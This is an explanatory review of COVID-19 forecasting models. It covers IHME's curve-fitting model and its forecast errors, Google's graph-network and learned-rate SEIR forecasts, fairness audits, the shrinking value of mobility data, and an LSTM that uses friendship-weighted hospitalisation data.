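Here $t$ is the number of days since the death rate in that place passed 0.31 per million. The final level is $p$, the growth parameter $\alpha$ sets how steeply the curve climbs, and $\beta$ is the date of the inflection, when half of all the deaths have happened. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve:

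$$d(t)=\frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\;e^{-\alpha^2(t-\beta)^2}$$

This is a bell curve with its peak at $\beta$. Time enters only through the square of $t-\beta$, so the curve is symmetric, and no choice of $p$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives a fast rise and a slow decline. If a state takes 25 days to climb from 10 deaths a day to its peak, the model predicts that it will take another 25 days to fall back to 10.

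An epidemic can decline more slowly than it grew. If social distancing brings the reproduction number only just below 1, infections that rose quickly can take a month or more to halve.

The curve also has a weakness on the way up. Its daily growth rate is

$$g(t)=\frac{d'(t)}{d(t)}=2\alpha^2(\beta-t)$$

which shrinks by the same amount, $2\alpha^2$, every day and reaches zero at the peak. To date the peak, a forecaster therefore needs both today's growth rate and the speed at which it is shrinking. A week or two of data can give a fair idea of the growth rate but hardly any of the shrinkage.

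Suppose a state has 10 deaths a day and a growth rate of 0.25, which means that deaths are rising by about 28% a day. If the growth rate falls by 0.01 a day, deaths will peak in 25 days at about 228 a day, and about 5,700 people will die in total. If it falls by 0.0125 a day, deaths will peak in 20 days at about 122 a day, and the total will be about 2,700. The two curves are almost the same up to today. A week ago, the first was at 1.4 deaths a day and the second at 1.3, a difference too small to detect in death records.

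### Borrowing the peak from Wuhan

A state's own deaths couldn't show when they would peak, so IHME used data from places further into their epidemics. Its mixed-effects model gave each place its own parameters but pulled them towards a shared pattern, most strongly where local data were scarcest. The model also included social distancing as a covariate, an extra input that shifts the curve. IHME counted the days between a place passing the death threshold and its government closing schools and businesses and telling people to stay at home. A longer delay moved the predicted peak later.

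On 26 March only Wuhan had passed its peak. IHME therefore based its forecast peaks for states such as Ohio and Texas largely on how long deaths in Wuhan had kept rising after a very strict lockdown. IHME also assumed that states without the full set of measures would adopt the rest within a week.

The update of 5 April added seven regions of Spain and Italy to the model, according to *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*, a copy of the announcement on the New Hampshire news site Manchester Ink Link. Deaths in those regions had peaked sooner after distancing began than in Wuhan, so the forecast peak moved earlier in several American states. IHME also stopped giving every kind of distancing measure equal weight, and instead derived three sets of weights from phone mobility data and combined the results. By mid-April the model included 13 places where deaths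 had peaked, two of them counties in Washington state.

By then some peaks, including New York's, were lasting much longer than a single bell curve allowed. For places with at least 18 days of data, IHME began to add up 13 bell curves, centred every two days from 12 days before the estimated peak to 12 days after it, with weights chosen to fit the data. The sum can have a flat top or lean to one side. But each curve still falls as fast as it rises, and the last is centred only 12 days after the estimated peak, so the model still could not produce a decline lasting months.

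### From deaths to beds

IHME calculated the number of beds needed from its forecast of deaths. It assumed a certain number of hospital admissions for each death, the share of those patients who would go to intensive care, and a typical length of stay. The number of occupied beds is roughly the daily admissions multiplied by the average stay, so an error in either one causes a roughly proportional error in the bed forecast.

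Both were badly off at first. IHME took its ratio of 11.1 admissions per death from an early CDC report on 509 admissions and 46 deaths. A ratio like this is probably too high in a growing epidemic, because some of the patients already admitted will die later. On 5 April IHME replaced it with figures from state governments on 16,352 admissions and 2,908 deaths. It estimated separate ratios for states with enough data and used 7.1 for the others. It also revised the lengths of stay:

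| Assumption | 26 March to 2 April | From 5 April |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions per death | 11.1 | 7.1, or the state's own ratio |
| Stay of survivors who did not need intensive care | 15 days | 8 days |
| Stay of survivors who needed intensive care | 8 days | 20 days, 13 of them in the ICU |
| Time from admission to death | 8 or 10 days, depending on age | 6 days |

Outside intensive care, the new ratio and the shorter stay together cut the beds needed for a given number of deaths by about two-thirds. The longer ICU stay offset part of this. In three days, the forecast of beds needed nationally at the peak fell from 262,092 to 140,823, and the forecast of ICU beds fell from 39,727 to 29,210. The forecast of daily deaths at the peak rose from 2,644 to 3,130 over the same three days, so the drop in beds came entirely from the changes in how the model converted deaths into beds.

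Christopher Murray, IHME's director, attributed the revisions to "a massive infusion of new data", and IHME (2020) presented them as a sign that the forecasts were becoming more accurate. That explanation is true but incomplete, because the earlier intervals should have allowed for how little IHME knew. The forecast of 2 April gave a range of 123,885 to 417,672 beds for 15 April, less than two weeks ahead. The mid-April version put the number for the same day at 68,884, far below the bottom of that range. The later number is also a model estimate, with an interval of 34,599 to 175,312, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the forecasts were unstable than that they were wrong. The instability alone made planning difficult. On 2 April, according to Manchester Ink Link, IHME expected the country to be 87,674 beds short at the peak, and two weeks later it expected a shortage of 9,079.

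### The national death forecast

The forecast of total US deaths moved less than the bed forecast during April and then nearly doubled in early May.

| Forecast | US deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| 2 April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 |
| Mid-April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |
| 27 April | over 74,000 | |
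| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |

The first four forecasts covered the first wave, which IHME expected to be over by the end of July, and the last two ran to August. KFF Health News' *Popular Model Adjusts Forecast To 74K U.S. Deaths By August* (2020) reported the 27 April increase.

The mid-April forecast failed fastest. It predicted 60,308 deaths by the end of July, but the reported toll had reached 60,316 by the end of April, according to CIDRAP's *CDC: US COVID-19 death toll likely higher than reported*. The true toll had probably passed the forecast sooner, since CDC's figures on deaths from all causes suggested as many as 9,000 uncounted COVID-19 deaths. Reported deaths passed 150,000 before the end of July, exceeding even the forecast's upper limit of 140,381.

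The gap between IHME's forecasts and actual deaths probably arose because IHME expected deaths to fall about as fast as they had risen, and they fell more slowly. Each release assumed that social distancing would continue, so the forecasts can be defended as scenarios. Many states began to lift restrictions in late April and May, which may explain part of the gap at the end of July. It can't explain the gap at the end of April, because people who died by then had mostly caught the virus weeks earlier, while the restrictions were still in force.

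### New York

New York had the largest early epidemic, and its governor, Andrew Cuomo, openly relied on projections until he renounced them in May, saying "They were all wrong". On 27 March, IHME forecast 10,243 deaths in the state, and three days later it forecast 15,546. Its 4 May forecast was 32,132, with an interval of 29,248 to 37,136. The lower bound of that interval was above the upper bounds of both March intervals (26,444 and 22,255).

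Chin and colleagues compared each IHME forecast of ICU beds with the number in use. Every forecast issued from 25 to 31 March was too high for 1 April, which was at most a week away. The true number lay outside all of the 95% intervals, although these were between 5,000 and 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April to early June, the forecasts were too low. In late April, the model predicted that ICU use in New York would fall to zero by the middle of May, which did not happen.

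The two errors probably have different causes. The early forecasts used the inflated ratio of admissions to deaths. Murray told The Spokesman-Review in early April that New York's real ratio was about 7 to 1. At the time, the model still projected that the state would be almost 12,500 hospital beds short at its peak. PharmaLive reported that same week that New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, had said hospitalisations had stabilised and the city needed fewer ventilators than projected. The later forecasts followed the symmetrical curve, so their predicted bed use fell too soon.

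Overestimating the need for beds can also do harm. Chin and colleagues cite a New York State directive of 25 March, under which hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes because officials expected to run out of beds. More than 5,800 people died in the state's nursing homes. IHME is very unlikely to have caused that decision, since its first forecasts came out at almost the same time. But the example shows what a general expectation that hospitals would overflow could lead to, and IHME's early forecasts supported that expectation.

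### Testing the intervals

An error in the median forecast matters less if the interval around it reflects the real uncertainty. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked IHME's intervals for daily deaths in each state. If the 95% intervals had been right, about 5% of states would have reported a number outside them on any given day. For IHME's original model, the share was between 51% and 76%, depending on the day, even for forecasts made only one day ahead.

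In early April IHME began to withhold part of the data, measure the model's error in predicting it, and widen the uncertainty intervals to match. More of the actual death counts then fell inside the intervals, but Marchant and colleagues attribute this to the wider intervals and not to better forecasts. Chin and colleagues, who include all five members of that team, followed the New York forecasts through the later versions. In the last week of March, 45.7% of daily death counts fell outside the intervals forecast one to 14 days ahead. From 3 April to 3 May the share fell to 26%, still well above the 5% expected of 95% intervals, even though the intervals ran from roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day. IHME's new model of 4 May narrowed the intervals again, and the share outside rose to 47.4%.

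The intervals of the original model and of the May version did better a week ahead than one day ahead. A likely reason is that the original intervals described uncertainty about the smooth curve, while reported deaths jump around it from day to day. Part of the problem therefore came from the data. New York's daily counts differed between the five sources that Chin and colleagues compared, and one source recorded a negative number of deaths for 19 April after a correction. But a hospital or a governor who read "95%" beside a forecast of daily deaths would have expected the reported number to fall inside the interval.

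Other models were also inaccurate. Chin and colleagues tested three others that forecast daily deaths in New York, and only 10.2% of all the predictions came within 10% of the figures each model had been trained on. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's intervals came closest to 95% coverage, but its forecasts began on 16 April, too late to inform the decisions made in March.

### The critics and the change of model

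Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) published the best-known criticism, *Caution Warranted*, on 14 April, before most of this record existed. The three epidemiologists and statisticians agreed with IHME that demand for beds might exceed capacity and that distancing should continue, but objected that the forecasts had "no epidemiologic basis". The model did not include infection or transmission, so it could not represent a second wave. They compared it to Farr's law, an old method that also fits a bell curve to the start of an epidemic, and pointed out that many different curves fit early data equally well.

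They also doubted that one place's epidemic could be used to forecast another's. The method assumed that distancing would work in Georgia as it had in Hubei, though China had imposed stricter rules after only 17 deaths. The places that peaked first shaped the forecasts for everywhere else, and they were likely to be the ones that had controlled the virus best. The public was reading the top of the forecast interval as a worst case, but the model implied that fewer than 5% of people would be infected, and a larger epidemic could kill far more people than the upper limit.

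Jewell and colleagues proved right on most of these points over the next weeks. Their suggestion that the model might be reliable for short-term projections was too generous, because the interval tests showed that it was unreliable even for the next day.

IHME had already conceded some of this in its April paper, which gives as the study's main limitation that the curves observed so far "define the likely trajectory" and restricts the forecasts to the first wave. It responded more fully by changing the model. On 4 May IHME (2020) announced a hybrid with the fitted curve as its first stage and an SEIR model as its second. Transmission now depended on mobility, population density, testing and temperature, so the forecast could rise again if people started to mix. On 29 May IHME replaced the bell curve entirely with a spline, a flexible curve with no fixed shape, fitted to the relation between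 deaths and cases.

The new model nearly doubled the forecast in a week, to 134,475 deaths. In its press release, IHME attributed the increase to rising mobility and the easing of restrictions that it expected in 31 states by 11 May. But IHME also cited changes to the death model in its technical update, which WNC Times reprinted in *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Modeling* (2020). GeekWire noticed that the new curves had a much longer tail than the old, roughly symmetrical ones. Some of the increase therefore came from correcting the earlier method, not from new information about the epidemic. The correction helped, since the interval of 95,092 to 242,890 contained the toll reported in early August, though the median was too low.

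### How the later versions compared

Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, screened 386 models and compared the seven that covered several countries and kept public, dated archives of their forecasts. Members of IHME's forecasting team conducted the study, so IHME was comparing its own model with its competitors' models, although it published the data and code for others to check.

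Among forecasts made in October 2020, IHME's had a median error of 9.4% in total deaths six weeks ahead. Only SIKJalpha, a model from the University of Southern California, did better, at 6.9%. At 12 weeks the two were almost level, at 24.6% and 23.7%, while the worst model had an error of 36.4%. By October IHME was using the spline and the SEIR model, so these results are not evidence that its March and April forecasts were accurate.

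The measure is also lenient, because Friedman and colleagues scored cumulative deaths, most of which had already happened when the forecast was made. Suppose a country has had 200,000 deaths and a model predicts 20,000 more, but 40,000 more people die. The model has missed half of the new deaths, yet its error in the cumulative total is only 8%. Past deaths do not reduce the error in predicting the date of a peak in this way. Six weeks ahead, the seven models missed the day of peak deaths by a median of 20 days and tended to put it too early.

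Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan (2023), in *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models*, used a harder test and included hospitals, which Friedman and colleagues had left out. One of the three worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which wanted to know whether such models could warn of shortages of ventilators and other devices. They scored each forecast only on the 28 days after it was made, in the run-up to state-level peaks in the spring and summer of 2020. IHME's forecasts of deaths were off by 42% on average, compared with 33% for the best of the four models tested, built by the independent data scientist Youyang Gu.

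IHME's average error for hospitalisations was 89%. It was the only group whose archive allowed this test, so nobody knows whether other groups would have done better. Before a peak, its forecasts correctly placed the peak in the future 86% of the time. In the two weeks after a peak, when a hospital has to decide whether to reopen its operating theatres, they correctly placed the peak in the past only 49% of the time. Ten of the 12 hospital peaks came in the summer, after IHME had added transmission to the model. Even with this change, the model did not reliably estimate beds from deaths, and hospitals with their own admissions data could plan from those instead.

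## Google's county forecasts: mobility networks and an epidemic model with learned rates

When IHME rebuilt its model in May 2020, it made transmission depend partly on how much people moved around. Two teams at Google used the same idea that summer but relied far more on machine learning. The Google Research team trained a neural network on trips between US counties, without any epidemic equations. The Google Cloud team kept the equations of a compartmental model and used machine learning to set their rates. Google Cloud turned its model into a free public forecasting service.

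### A graph of counties and days

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). A graph neural network makes a prediction for each node from that node's data and its neighbours' data. *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Kapoor, Ben and colleagues, 2020) used a graph in which each node represented one US county on one day, with 100 layers, one for each day from 22 February to 31 May 2020.

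Spatial edges joined different counties on the same day. Each was weighted by the amount of travel between the two counties relative to the travel within one of them. Google measured this travel using phones whose owners had switched on Location History, which is off by default, and blurred the data to protect privacy. Unweighted temporal edges joined each county to itself on the seven previous days.

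Each node also held the county's past cases and deaths, along with the change in visits to six kinds of place, including workplaces, parks and transit stations. A value of −0.25 for transit stations meant a quarter fewer visits than in January and early February. By April, travel from Snohomish County to neighbouring King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, had fallen by 64%, and travel to King County from distant counties had fallen by nearly 100%.

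The network combines the data of neighbouring counties by message passing. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers that describes county $i$, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, one step is

$$m_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)}F(h_i,h_j), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}}=G(h_i,m_i)$$

The function $F$ turns each neighbour's description into a message, and $G$ combines the sum of the messages with the county's own description. Training sets both functions. In a much simplified example, a county's description is just its daily cases, and $F$ multiplies a neighbour's cases by the weight of the edge. County A has 10 cases a day. Its neighbours B and C have 100 and 20, with weights of 0.05 and 0.02. The messages to A add up to 0.05 × 100 + 0.02 × 20, or 5.4, and $G$ combines this sum with A's own 10. In a second step, A also receives information from the neighbours of B and C, because B and C received it in the first.

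Kapoor and colleagues used two such steps, each with the 32 neighbours with the strongest links. The network first condensed a county's last seven days of data into a short list of numbers, then attached that list again after each step so that the neighbours' data would not obscure the county's own. A final layer predicted the number of new cases on the following day.

### The test in May 2020

The team trained the network on data from March and April and tested it on May, in the 20 most populous counties. They compared it with ARIMA, a standard statistical time-series model, and with two neural networks, LSTM and Seq2Seq, that process a county's history in order but don't use a graph.

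| Model | Error in total cases | Error in new cases | Correlation with new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's new cases repeated | 0.0127 | 0.970 | 0.185 |
| ARIMA | 0.0124 | 0.922 | 0.145 |
| ARIMA with mobility | 0.0144 | 0.962 | 0.097 |
| LSTM | 0.0125 | 0.917 | 0.154 |
| LSTM with mobility | 0.0121 | 0.916 | 0.186 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.0118 | 0.847 | 0.102 |
| Seq2Seq with mobility | 0.0116 | 0.863 | 0.280 |
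| Graph network with mobility | 0.0109 | 0.798 | 0.223 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, so they measure the ratio between the predicted and actual numbers. The graph network's error of 0.0109 for total cases, 6% lower than the next best, means it was typically off by about 1.1%. But a county's running total barely changes in a day. Predicting no new cases at all gave totals that correlated with the real ones at 0.9981, slightly better than the graph network's 0.9980.

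New cases are harder to forecast. The graph network's error of 0.798 corresponds to a factor of about 2.2, so for a county that went on to report 100 new cases, a typical forecast would have been about 45 or 220. Repeating the previous day's number was off by a factor of about 2.6. Some of this error comes from irregular reporting of daily counts, which no model could have predicted. Still, the graph network was only modestly better than simple methods, and a forecast one day ahead gives a hospital too little time to do much.

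The experiment also can't show where the improvement came from, because the team never ran the graph network without mobility data. Among the other models, mobility data helped the LSTM slightly, improved Seq2Seq on two of the three measures and made ARIMA worse on all three. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that ARIMA relied on a fixed relation between movement and cases, which no longer held when people began moving around more in late May. *Spatial-Temporal Synchronous Graph Transformer network (STSGT) for COVID-19 forecasting* (2022) dismisses graph-network forecasts from the summer of 2020, arguing that the datasets were too small to draw an inference. Researchers are still developing the method, for example in *Spatio-temporal stochastic graph-based learning for infectious disease forecasting* (2026).

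### An SEIR model with hospitals and unseen infections

Google Cloud launched its COVID-19 Public Forecasts on 3 August 2020 with guidance from the Harvard Global Health Institute. Sava (2020), in *Google Cloud AI and Harvard Global Health Institute Collaborate*, suggested that hospitals could use them to plan staffing, protective equipment and scheduling. The first forecasts covered US states and counties for the next 14 days. In November, Pfister (2020) announced in *Google Cloud, Harvard Global Health Institute release improved COVID-19 Public Forecasts* that Google had extended the horizon to 28 days and added Japan.

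Arık, Li and colleagues (2020) described the model in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*. They started from SEIR and split the infectious group in two. Everyone who becomes infectious is at first undocumented, meaning no test has found the infection. Some recover unnoticed, and others test positive and become documented. They also added compartments for patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators, and for deaths. A patient on a ventilator counts in all three hospital compartments.

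In a standard SEIR model the rates at which people move between compartments are fixed numbers. Here a small formula calculates each rate afresh for every place and day:

$$v_i[t]=v_L+(v_U-v_L)\,\sigma\big(c+b_i+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i[t]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The inputs $\mathbf{x}_i[t]$ are the covariates for place $i$ on day $t$, such as mobility or school closures, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds their weights. The constant $c$ is the same for every place, and $b_i$ adjusts for place $i$. The function $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, which keeps the rate between its limits $v_L$ and $v_U$. These limits are 0 and 1 for contact rates, and 0 and 0.1 for most other rates.

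The team chose by hand which covariates could affect which rates. Mobility and government restrictions affect only the contact rates, while testing data affect the rate of diagnosis, and income and the share of people over 60 affect recovery and death. All places share the same weights, so forecasts for a county with few cases also draw on data from other places. Unlike the graph network, the model doesn't include infected people traveling between counties, so it predicts spread only within each county.

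### One day in the equations

Leaving out reinfection and vaccination, the main equations for one day are

$$\begin{aligned}
S[t]-S[t-1] &= -(\beta_d I_d+\beta_u I_u)\,\frac{S}{N}\\
E[t]-E[t-1] &= (\beta_d I_d+\beta_u I_u)\,\frac{S}{N}-\alpha E\\
I_u[t]-I_u[t-1] &= \alpha E-(\rho_u+\gamma)I_u\\
I_d[t]-I_d[t-1] &= \gamma I_u-(\rho_d+\kappa_d+h)I_d
\end{aligned}$$

The values on the right are from the previous day, and $u$ and $d$ stand for undocumented and documented. The contact rates are $\beta$, the recovery rates $\rho$, the death rate $\kappa_d$, the rate of diagnosis $\gamma$ and the rate of hospital admission $h$. People leave the exposed group at rate $\alpha$.

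Take an invented state of one million people. Suppose that its constants $c+b_i$ add up to −1.5, that mobility has a weight of 2 and currently stands at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that closed schools contribute −0.5. The total is −1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = −1, and $\sigma(-1)$ gives a contact rate of 0.269 for undocumented people. Documented people mostly isolate, so let their contact rate be 0.1. With 950,000 people still susceptible, 4,000 undocumented and 1,000 documented infections, the number of new infections is

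$$(0.1\times1{,}000+0.269\times4{,}000)\times0.95\approx1{,}117$$

For the other rates, let $\alpha$ be 0.18, $\rho_u$ and $\rho_d$ 0.08, $\gamma$ 0.05, $h$ 0.01 and $\kappa_d$ 0.001. The state then changes as follows:

| Group | Before | Arrive | Leave | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 950,000 | 0 | 1,117 become infected | 948,883 |
| Exposed | 5,000 | 1,117 | 900 become infectious | 5,217 |
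| Undocumented | 4,000 | 900 | 320 recover, 200 test positive | 4,380 |
| Documented | 1,000 | 200 | 80 recover, 10 go to hospital, 1 dies | 1,109 |
| In hospital | 100 | 10 | 6 go home, 1 dies | 103 |

If mobility rises to 0.75, the total inside $\sigma$ becomes −0.5, the contact rate rises to 0.378 and there are 1,530 new infections instead of 1,117. The number of hospital patients on the next day is still 103, because the extra infected people first have to pass through the exposed, undocumented and documented groups. They spend an average of more than five days in the exposed group alone. Because of this delay, mobility could give early warning of hospital demand.

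The reproduction number also follows from the rates. In a fully susceptible population it is

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\beta_u}{\rho_u+\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{\rho_u+\gamma}\cdot\frac{\beta_d}{\rho_d+\kappa_d+h}$$

The first term is the number of people someone infects before diagnosis. The second is the number they infect after diagnosis, multiplied by the chance of ever being diagnosed. In the example, the reproduction number is 2.5 before the rise in mobility and 3.3 after.

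### Training through the equations

The true contact rate for Ohio on a given day is unknown, so the team couldn't train the rate formulas directly. Instead, they trained the whole model end to end. The program starts with arbitrary weights, runs the equations forward day by day and compares the results with the reported cases, deaths and hospital patients. It then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process. The model infers the number of undocumented infections from their effect on the reported figures.

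Each day's result is the starting point for the next day, so small errors can grow quickly. During training, the program therefore blended some of its results with the reported numbers, a technique called partial teacher forcing. This mattered more than anything else the team tested. For forecasts made on 25 May 2020, the average error in deaths per state was 33 with the technique and 793 without it.

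Forecasting also requires future values of the covariates, such as mobility. A separate machine-learning program, XGBoost, extrapolates each covariate from its own past. The predicted mobility therefore only continues recent trends, which limits how much warning the forecasts can provide of a sudden change in behaviour.

The team presented the learned weights as a way to understand the epidemic. In the 2020 version, mobility raised the contact rate, while school closures and bans on gatherings lowered it. That result is plausible, but it is weak evidence about any single measure because governments often introduced several at once. The later version can't confirm it because the team penalized negative mobility weights and positive restriction weights during training.

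### Google against a single data scientist

Youyang Gu's model, which had the lowest error for deaths in the comparison by Dautel and colleagues, was much simpler. It was a standard SEIR simulator with fixed rates and an allowance for reopening, and it used no mobility data or other covariates. Gu used machine learning only to tune the simulator, through an automated search for the settings whose results best matched the data.

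Arık and colleagues compared their 2020 model's 14-day forecasts of deaths per state with those of Gu's model and several others. The University of Texas model, included below, based its forecasts on social distancing as measured by phone location data.

| Forecast date, 2020 | Google | Gu | University of Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | 35.8 | 46.5 | 43.7 |
| 26 May | 29.4 | 37.7 | 43.8 |
| 2 June | 32.8 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
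| 9 June | 28.8 | 22.3 | 33.5 |
| 16 June | 31.4 | 32.1 | 48.9 |
| 23 June | 63.8 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| 30 June | 46.5 | 35.1 | 34.1 |
| Average | 38.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 |

Google's model had a lower error than Gu's on four of the seven dates, though on two of those the difference was less than one death. Gu's average error over all seven was slightly lower. Google's team made its forecasts retrospectively, from the data available on each date, while Gu's were already public at the time. Gu's model, which one person built without covariates, was therefore at least as good as Google's, which used more than a dozen. However, Google's model also forecast cases and hospital patients, and it beat IHME's on all six dates that the team compared.

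### The prospective evaluation

Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021), in *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, ran a stricter test. They published a 28-day forecast every day for eight weeks, up to 9 January 2021, and scored each one once the 28 days had passed. Data errors and software bugs prevented seven of the 56 forecasts for the United States and 12 of those for Japan. The national errors, with 95% confidence intervals for some of them, were:

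| Quantity forecast | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| New deaths over 28 days | 7.1% (5.8 to 8.5) | 28.8% (22.3 to 35.3) |
| Total cases | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| New cases over 28 days | 18.6% (14.6 to 22.6) | 26.7% (16.0 to 37.4) |
| Hospitalisations | 59.0% (41.3 to 76.7) | no data |
| Intensive care | 66.1% (40.2 to 92.0) | no data |
| Mechanical ventilation | 51.7% (37.0 to 66.5) | no data |

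As in the comparison that included IHME's model, the errors for totals look small because the totals include past deaths and cases. An error of 7.1% for new US deaths is still impressive four weeks ahead, in the middle of the winter surge. But in a national figure, an overestimate for Texas can cancel an underestimate for Ohio. The average error for a single state was 24.2% for new deaths and 37.8% for new cases. In Japan, most prefectures had fewer than 30 deaths in 28 days, so the model had less to learn from.

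Google's hospital forecasts were more accurate than most of those they were compared with, but their error of 59% is too large for deciding how many beds to open. The training may be partly responsible, because the team weighted errors in hospital numbers a tenth as heavily as errors in cases and deaths, and errors in intensive care and ventilator numbers a hundredth as heavily.

Errors grew with the forecast horizon. In the 2020 tests, the county forecasts of 9 June were off by an average of 1.02 deaths per county after seven days and 1.36 after 14. Both numbers are small mainly because few people died in most counties. Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*, measured the same effect for 36 models that forecast county cases between July 2020 and October 2022. They analysed the square root of the error, which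 was 12% higher at two weeks than at one, 21% higher at three and 30% higher at four. The four-week figure corresponds to an increase of roughly 70% in the error itself.

Google surveyed organisations that used the forecasts and found that some had used them in decisions about allocating resources and state-wide distancing measures. The survey couldn't show whether the forecasts made those decisions better.

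### Were the forecasts equally good for everyone?

Testing was less available in some communities, and phone data cover some groups better than others, so a model's forecasts could easily be less accurate for some counties. Tsai, Arik and colleagues (2022), who include several of the model's developers, warn in *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting* that inequities in data can carry over into forecasts. Google's *COVID-19 Public Forecasts*, a case study of the fairness review, explains that the team had no forecasts for separate racial groups, so it used counties with many residents from a group as a stand-in for that group.

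The first review, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and Harvard release COVID-19 prediction models*, reported that the forecasts had lower errors than a comparison model in predominantly African American, Hispanic and white counties. The forecasts could still have been less accurate in some of these groups of counties than in others. The 2021 evaluation examined such differences and found links between percentage errors and several demographic variables, but for most subgroups only small correlations remained after adjustment for the other variables.

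Abrar and colleagues audited 36 models and got less reassuring results. On their square-root scale, errors were 21.6% higher for Hispanic populations than for white ones, 2.4% lower for Black populations and 48.5% lower for Asian populations. Errors were 6.5% higher in small towns and rural counties than in large metropolitan areas. In places, they describe the 21.6% as the effect of each additional 1% of Hispanic residents. That can't be right, because a county with ten percentage points more Hispanic residents would then have about seven times the error. The figure makes sense as a comparison between an entirely Hispanic county and an entirely white one.

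The audit doesn't necessarily contradict Google's result, because Abrar and colleagues divided errors by population. A county where more people caught the virus would therefore tend to have a larger error even if its forecast was equally accurate in percentage terms. But for a health department that has to find beds, the number of unexpected patients matters more than the percentage error. Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues have since proposed a method to reduce such gaps (*Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, 2026).

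### Did mobility data keep their value?

Chang and colleagues made the best-known case for detailed mobility data in *Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening*, published in *Nature*. They combined an SEIR model with phone data from the company SafeGraph on visits to individual venues. According to *What's next*, a review of how models can address health disparities, people in lower-income areas reduced their movements less, and in the model more of them caught the virus at particular venues because those places were more crowded. The model assumed that crowding increases transmission, as the review points out, so its result is a possible explanation for unequal infection rates but does not test that explanation.

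Chang and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if certain places reopened. Mobility data can be very useful for exploring such scenarios without improving a forecast. Recent case counts already reflect the effects of earlier movements, so mobility data improves a forecast only if it adds information those counts don't yet show.

In Google's own tests, that gain seems to have shrunk quickly. Arık and colleagues ran the 2020 model with and without the formulas that link rates to covariates. The formulas cut the error in predicted state deaths by 52% for forecasts made on 25 May, 35% for 1 June and 8% for 8 June. Three dates are too few to establish a trend, and the formulas include much more than mobility. But in the 2021 evaluation, learning the rates from covariates instead of keeping them constant improved death forecasts by only 1.6% (±2.9 points) and case forecasts by 2.2% (±3.7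 points), and neither improvement is distinguishable from zero.

The audit by Abrar and colleagues found a similar result over a longer period. After adjustment for model type, forecast horizon and phase of the pandemic, models that used mobility data had errors only 0.4% lower than models that did not, again on the square-root scale. Teams that used mobility data may have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the data's effect. But if mobility had still been a strong predictor, the difference would probably have been larger.

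This is probably because movement stopped being a good measure of risky contact. In March 2020, people who stayed at home avoided nearly all contacts, and mobility and transmission fell together. Later changes in risk did not show up in the phone data. People went out but wore masks or met outdoors, and then vaccines and new variants changed how likely a contact was to cause an infection or a hospital stay.

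### Friendships in place of trips

Information about other places can still help a forecast even if daily mobility doesn't. Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, tested this for daily hospital admissions in US states. They used Facebook friendships as a measure of how closely two states are connected. For each state, they averaged the admission rates of all the other states, giving more weight to those where its residents have more friends:

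$$\text{SPH}_{i,t}=\sum_j \text{rate}_{j,t}\,\frac{SC_{ij}}{\sum_h SC_{ih}}$$

SPH stands for "social proximity to hospitalizations", and $SC_{ij}$ is the number of friendships between states $i$ and $j$ divided by the product of their numbers of Facebook users. If a state had 60% of its connections with a state reporting 2 admissions per 10,000 people and 40% with one reporting 1, its SPH would be 1.6. The friendships hardly change from day to day, so daily changes in SPH come almost entirely from changes in admissions.

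The forecasting model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order and learns what to remember from earlier in it. One branch processed the last seven days of data and another the last 28, and the final forecast was the median of the forecasts from 15 such networks. Wang and colleagues tested it retrospectively on the Delta wave of 2021 and the Omicron wave of the following winter. The table shows the average error in daily admissions per state over the 28 days of each forecast.

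| Model | Delta | Omicron |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with friendship-weighted admissions | 44.1 | 65.7 |
| LSTM without them | not reported | 78.7 |
| LSTM with friendship-weighted admissions and cases | not reported | 127.3 |
| Forecast Hub median ensemble | 50.1 | 108.1 |
| Forecast Hub baseline | 57.2 | 132.3 |

Friendship-weighted admissions reduced the Omicron error by 16%, or about 13 admissions per state per day. The network was already much more accurate than the Hub's ensemble without them, so spatial information accounted for less than a third of its advantage. Adding friendship-weighted cases nearly doubled the error. During Omicron, many people tested at home and a much smaller share of infections led to a hospital stay, so reported cases in connected states had become a misleading guide to admissions.

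The LSTM's lead over the Hub is probably overstated. The table compares the LSTM's retrospective forecasts with forecasts that the Hub's teams made in real time, although Wang and colleagues did submit forecasts to the Hub at various points in the pandemic. Wang and colleagues also scored every model on seven-day averages of admissions, while the Hub's teams were trying to predict the unsmoothed daily numbers. The comparison with and without the friendship data has neither problem, since the same team produced both versions and tested them the same way.

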